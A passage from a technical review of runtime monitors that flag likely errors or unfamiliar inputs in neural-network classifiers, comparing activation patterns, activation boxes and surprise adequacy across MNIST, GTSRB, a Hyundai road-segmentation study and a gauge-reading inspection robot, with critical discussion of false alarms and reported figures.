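| Stop sign | 2 | 7.1% | 41.2% | 7 |
| Stop sign | 3 | 4.6% | 54.5% | 6 |

A larger $\gamma$ makes the warnings rarer and more often right, but the monitor misses more errors. With $\gamma = 2$, it missed 100 of the MNIST network's 119 errors. Its warnings were still informative, since only 1.2 percent of all the answers were wrong. Cheng and colleagues do not report how many errors a user would have found by checking the 60 digits with the lowest MSP instead, so we can't tell from the table whether monitoring the hidden layer worked any better. The figure of 54.5 percent for stop signs comes from six errors in 11 warnings, so the true share could plausibly be between about 23 and 83 percent.

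Cheng and colleagues emphasise that the monitor warns only when no correctly classified training input of the predicted class had a pattern within the allowed distance of the new input's. They expect this certainty to make the monitor easier to certify for safety. However, it concerns only whether the pattern is new, and most of the warnings on MNIST were for inputs the network had classified correctly.

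### Recording the range of each activation

On-off patterns can't distinguish a weakly active unit from one that is far more active than it ever was in training. Henzinger, Lukina and Schilling (2019), in *Outside the Box*, therefore store, for each class, the lowest and highest activation of every unit over the correctly classified training inputs. These ranges form a box with one dimension per unit. The monitor warns if a new input's activations lie outside the box of the predicted class.

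In the earlier example with two hidden units, the vectors of class B were (4,4), (5,4) and (4,5), so its box runs from 4 to 5 in both directions. The remote input (10,10) lies outside this box and triggers a warning. An on-off monitor would accept (10,10) because both units are active, as they are for every training input in B. The box for class A runs from 0 to 1 in both directions. It excludes (2.5,2) but includes the corner (1,1), although no training input had both activations at 1.

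With hundreds of units, a box contains a vast number of such untested combinations. Henzinger and colleagues reduce the number by dividing each class into clusters and drawing a box around each cluster. For a layer of 512 units and ten classes with three boxes each, the summary still takes only 30,720 numbers, about a thousandth of a full CIFAR-10 reference set.

Boxes need many training images to avoid false alarms. Suppose a class has one box built from $n$ images, and a new image of the class comes from the same source. Each of the $n+1$ images is equally likely to have the highest activation of a given unit, and likewise the lowest, so the new image falls outside that unit's range with a probability of at most $2/(n+1)$. For a layer with $d$ units,

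$$P(\text{false alarm}) \le \frac{2d}{n+1}$$

The limit is 1.3 percent with 40 units and 6,000 images, roughly the size of an MNIST class, and 18 percent with 84 units and 912 images, the average for a GTSRB class. The real rate can be higher, because the network has adapted to its training images and because clustering leaves fewer images per box. Henzinger and colleagues had to use coarser clusters for the GTSRB traffic signs and enlarge the boxes by 10 percent.

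Henzinger and colleagues tested their monitor on MNIST, Fashion MNIST, CIFAR-10 and GTSRB, each time training a network on only some of the classes and then giving it test images from all of them. They present the shares of false alarms, detected errors and missed errors as bar charts without figures, so the results can't be compared exactly with Cheng and colleagues' percentages. The shares would also mean something different, because many of the test images belong to classes the network never learned. If a network knows two of the ten digits, about 80 percent of the test images show other digits, so warnings issued at random would be right about 80 percent of the time. The test mainly measures how well the monitor detects unseen classes. Henzinger and colleagues treat errors on familiar kinds of input as a separate problem.

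Their comparison with MSP is still useful for that purpose. Rejecting answers with an MSP below 0.9 or 0.99 worked poorly when the network knew few classes, because the network gave many unfamiliar images a probability close to 1. Combining the boxes with an MSP threshold was not clearly better than using the better of the two methods alone. In another test, they added the test images of the known classes to the boxes, which necessarily eliminated the false alarms, since a box always contains the inputs used to build it.

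The boxes were also fast. Checking 10,000 MNIST images in four layers took 2 seconds, while the on-off monitor took 17 seconds for one layer and ran out of memory on a layer of 84 units. More precise shapes with diagonal sides took 121 seconds and did worse in one layer than boxes did in four. *Customizable Reference Runtime Monitoring of Neural Networks using Resolution Boxes* (2021) kept boxes for similar computational reasons.

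*Runtime Monitoring DNN-Based Perception* (2023) describes a less strict variant that counts the units outside their bounds and warns only when the count exceeds a threshold. The overview also notes that the methods it covers are mostly generic and give little guidance on which layer to monitor or how to treat wrong answers to familiar inputs.

### Ranking inputs by surprise

If a monitor gives only a warning or no warning, an engineer can't use it to decide which of a thousand flagged inputs to examine first. Kim, Feldt and Yoo (2018), in *Guiding Deep Learning System Testing using Surprise Adequacy*, proposed a continuous score for choosing test inputs. They wanted inputs that were surprising compared with the training data, but not so surprising that they were irrelevant, such as a traffic sign for an animal classifier.

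One version, likelihood-based surprise, places a small bell-shaped curve on every stored vector of the predicted class, averages the curves to estimate the density at the new vector, and takes the negative logarithm. The other version uses distances. Let $h_a$ be the stored vector of the predicted class nearest to the new input, and $h_b$ the vector of any other class nearest to $h_a$. Then

$$\text{DSA}(x) = \frac{\lVert\phi(x)-h_a\rVert}{\lVert h_a-h_b\rVert}$$

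and a high value means high surprise. In the two-unit example, (1,1) scores 0.20, (2.5,2) scores 0.50 and (10,10) scores 1.38. Unlike the Trust Score, distance-based surprise rates (10,10) as less safe than (2.5,2), because the distance it divides by runs between two training vectors and does not grow as the new input moves away.

Kim, Feldt and Yoo report that detectors trained on surprise values separated adversarial images from unaltered ones with an AUROC of up to 1.00 on MNIST and 0.945 on CIFAR-10. The training data included 1,000 examples of the attack being tested, which a user facing a new attack would not have.

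In *Reducing DNN Labelling Cost using Surprise Adequacy*, Kim, Feldt and colleagues (2020) worked with the carmaker Hyundai on a network that assigns every pixel of a road image to a class such as lane, vehicle or road surface. Labelling these images by hand is expensive, so they asked whether Hyundai could skip the least surprising ones. They measured each pixel's surprise by its Mahalanobis distance to its class, then averaged the distances over each class in an image. This was about 220 times faster than the likelihood version and gave almost the same ranking.

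They compared surprise with the overlap between the predicted and hand-labelled areas, which is 1 for a perfect match and 0 for none. Over 2,186 test images, more surprising images tended to have less overlap, with rank correlations of −0.72 for the road surface, −0.56 for vehicles and −0.46 for lanes. If Hyundai had left the least surprising half of the images unlabelled, fewer than 5 percent of the skipped images would have had an overlap below 0.5 for vehicles, lanes or road markings. These are some of the better results for a hidden-layer score outside standard test collections, but they don't show whether skipping the images with the highest MSP would have saved as much labelling.

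Surprise was less helpful for choosing new training images. Adding images raised the average overlap for vehicle bodies from 0.383 to between 0.425 and 0.442. Choosing the most surprising images gave the best result when the researchers added 1,675 images but the worst when they added 3,375. Each result comes from a single training run.

### Later tests of surprise

Weiss, Chakraborty and Tonella (2021), in *A Review and Refinement of Surprise Adequacy*, trained the same MNIST network 100 times. Distance-based surprise separated ordinary from adversarial digits with an average AUROC of 0.971, and ordinary from corrupted digits with 0.835. The likelihood version averaged 0.924 on adversarial digits, but ranged from 0.882 to 0.963 across training runs. The paper also cites an earlier case in which choosing a different layer of the same network reduced the AUROC from 0.99 to 0.82. The distance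 version gave nearly the same results with a random third of the training data, which makes it more practical.

These tests ignored whether the network's answers were right. *Generating and Detecting True Ambiguity* (2022) came closer to that question by creating images that lie between two classes, such as a digit that could be a 3 or an 8. The networks' top answer was right for only about half of these images. The study compared 16 scores, including the three kinds of surprise, and measured how well each gave ordinary images more trust than difficult ones. The AUROC values for Fashion MNIST were as follows:

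| Score | Ambiguous | Adversarial | Corrupted | From another collection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | 0.91 | 0.61 | 0.71 | 0.73 |
| Distance-based surprise | 0.31 | 0.85 | 0.85 | 0.90 |
| Likelihood-based surprise | 0.16 | 0.75 | 0.74 | 0.86 |
| Mahalanobis surprise | 0.32 | 0.86 | 0.83 | 0.95 |

All three kinds of surprise beat MSP on unfamiliar images but did much worse than guessing on ambiguous ones. The training data included similar ambiguous images, so the test images' hidden representations were familiar even though the correct label was nearly random. The experiment thus reproduced the noisy dense region from the theoretical examples. An engineer who examined only surprising inputs would miss these errors, most of which MSP would flag.

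### An inspection robot

Ho, Ginting and colleagues tested a monitor for a robot that reads gauges in industrial buildings (*World Model Failure Classification and Anomaly Detection for Autonomous Inspection*, 2026). The monitor had to recognise successful readings, known kinds of failure such as a partly hidden gauge, and unfamiliar conditions such as glare or blur. It used hidden vectors from a network that predicts the next video frame, not from an ordinary classifier.

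Ho and colleagues trained one such network on successes and another on known failures. They then set a threshold for each on separate calibration videos, of which there were 45 successes and 37 failures. If a new video exceeded both thresholds, the monitor called it unfamiliar. With thresholds that 90 percent of the calibration videos stayed below, the two best scores gave these results:

| Score | Unfamiliar videos recognised | Known failures recognised | Successes recognised |
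|---|---|---|---|
| Mahalanobis distance | 100% | 90% | 90% |
| Error in predicting the next hidden vector | 91% | 92% | 91% |

The Mahalanobis distance recognised all 53 unfamiliar videos at every threshold Ho and colleagues tried, but they prefer the prediction error because the Mahalanobis distance tended to overfit the calibration set. This distance divides by the spread of the calibration examples, which is close to zero in many directions when there are too few varied examples. Any new video then looks remote, even a successful reading that just looks different. A monitor that rejects everything new will recognise every unfamiliar video, so the 100 percent is impressive only if the monitor also accepts new successes. The 90 percent figures for known cases are hard to check, since they don't correspond to a whole number of videos out of the 45 successes and 37 failures in the test set.

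The Mahalanobis distance identified successes and known failures about 9 seconds before a human observer did, in videos that lasted about 10 seconds on average. It may therefore have responded to something present in the recording from the start rather than to the developing failure. The prediction error was sensitive to the choice of threshold. Raising the threshold from the 90 to the 95 percent level reduced the share of unfamiliar videos it recognised from 91 to 77 percent.

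### Recorded data and practical use

All the error rates for these monitors come from recorded data. Hyundai's images already had labels when the researchers simulated skipping them, and Ho and colleagues computed their percentages from stored videos. Ho's group also ran the system live in an office on a Spot, a four-legged robot, but reported no error counts there. One classification took about three minutes, mostly because the data had to travel to an outside computer. Cheng and colleagues tried their monitor on a system that picks out the car ahead on a highway, but didn't report how many errors it caught. None of these studies measured whether the warnings reduced mistakes by people or machines.

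*Exploring ML testing in practice* (2022) reports that a team at Axis Communications, a maker of network cameras, compared surprise adequacy with other measures and chose a different one, partly because the surprise calculations did not scale to its data. In *Simple Techniques Work Surprisingly Well for Neural Network Test Prioritization* (2022), ranking an MNIST test set took 1,060 seconds with distance-based surprise, 60 seconds with the Mahalanobis version, and less than 2 seconds with a score computed from the softmax probabilities. Researchers still use all three kinds of surprise for comparison, as in *MetaSel* (2025), a study of how to select test inputs.

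False alarms may be a greater obstacle than computing time. The lowest warning rate in Cheng and colleagues' tests was 0.6 percent. At that rate, a camera that classifies 24 frames per second would trigger a warning every 7 seconds on average, though the warnings would probably come in bursts because neighbouring frames are similar. On MNIST, about two thirds of the warnings at the 0.6 percent rate were false.
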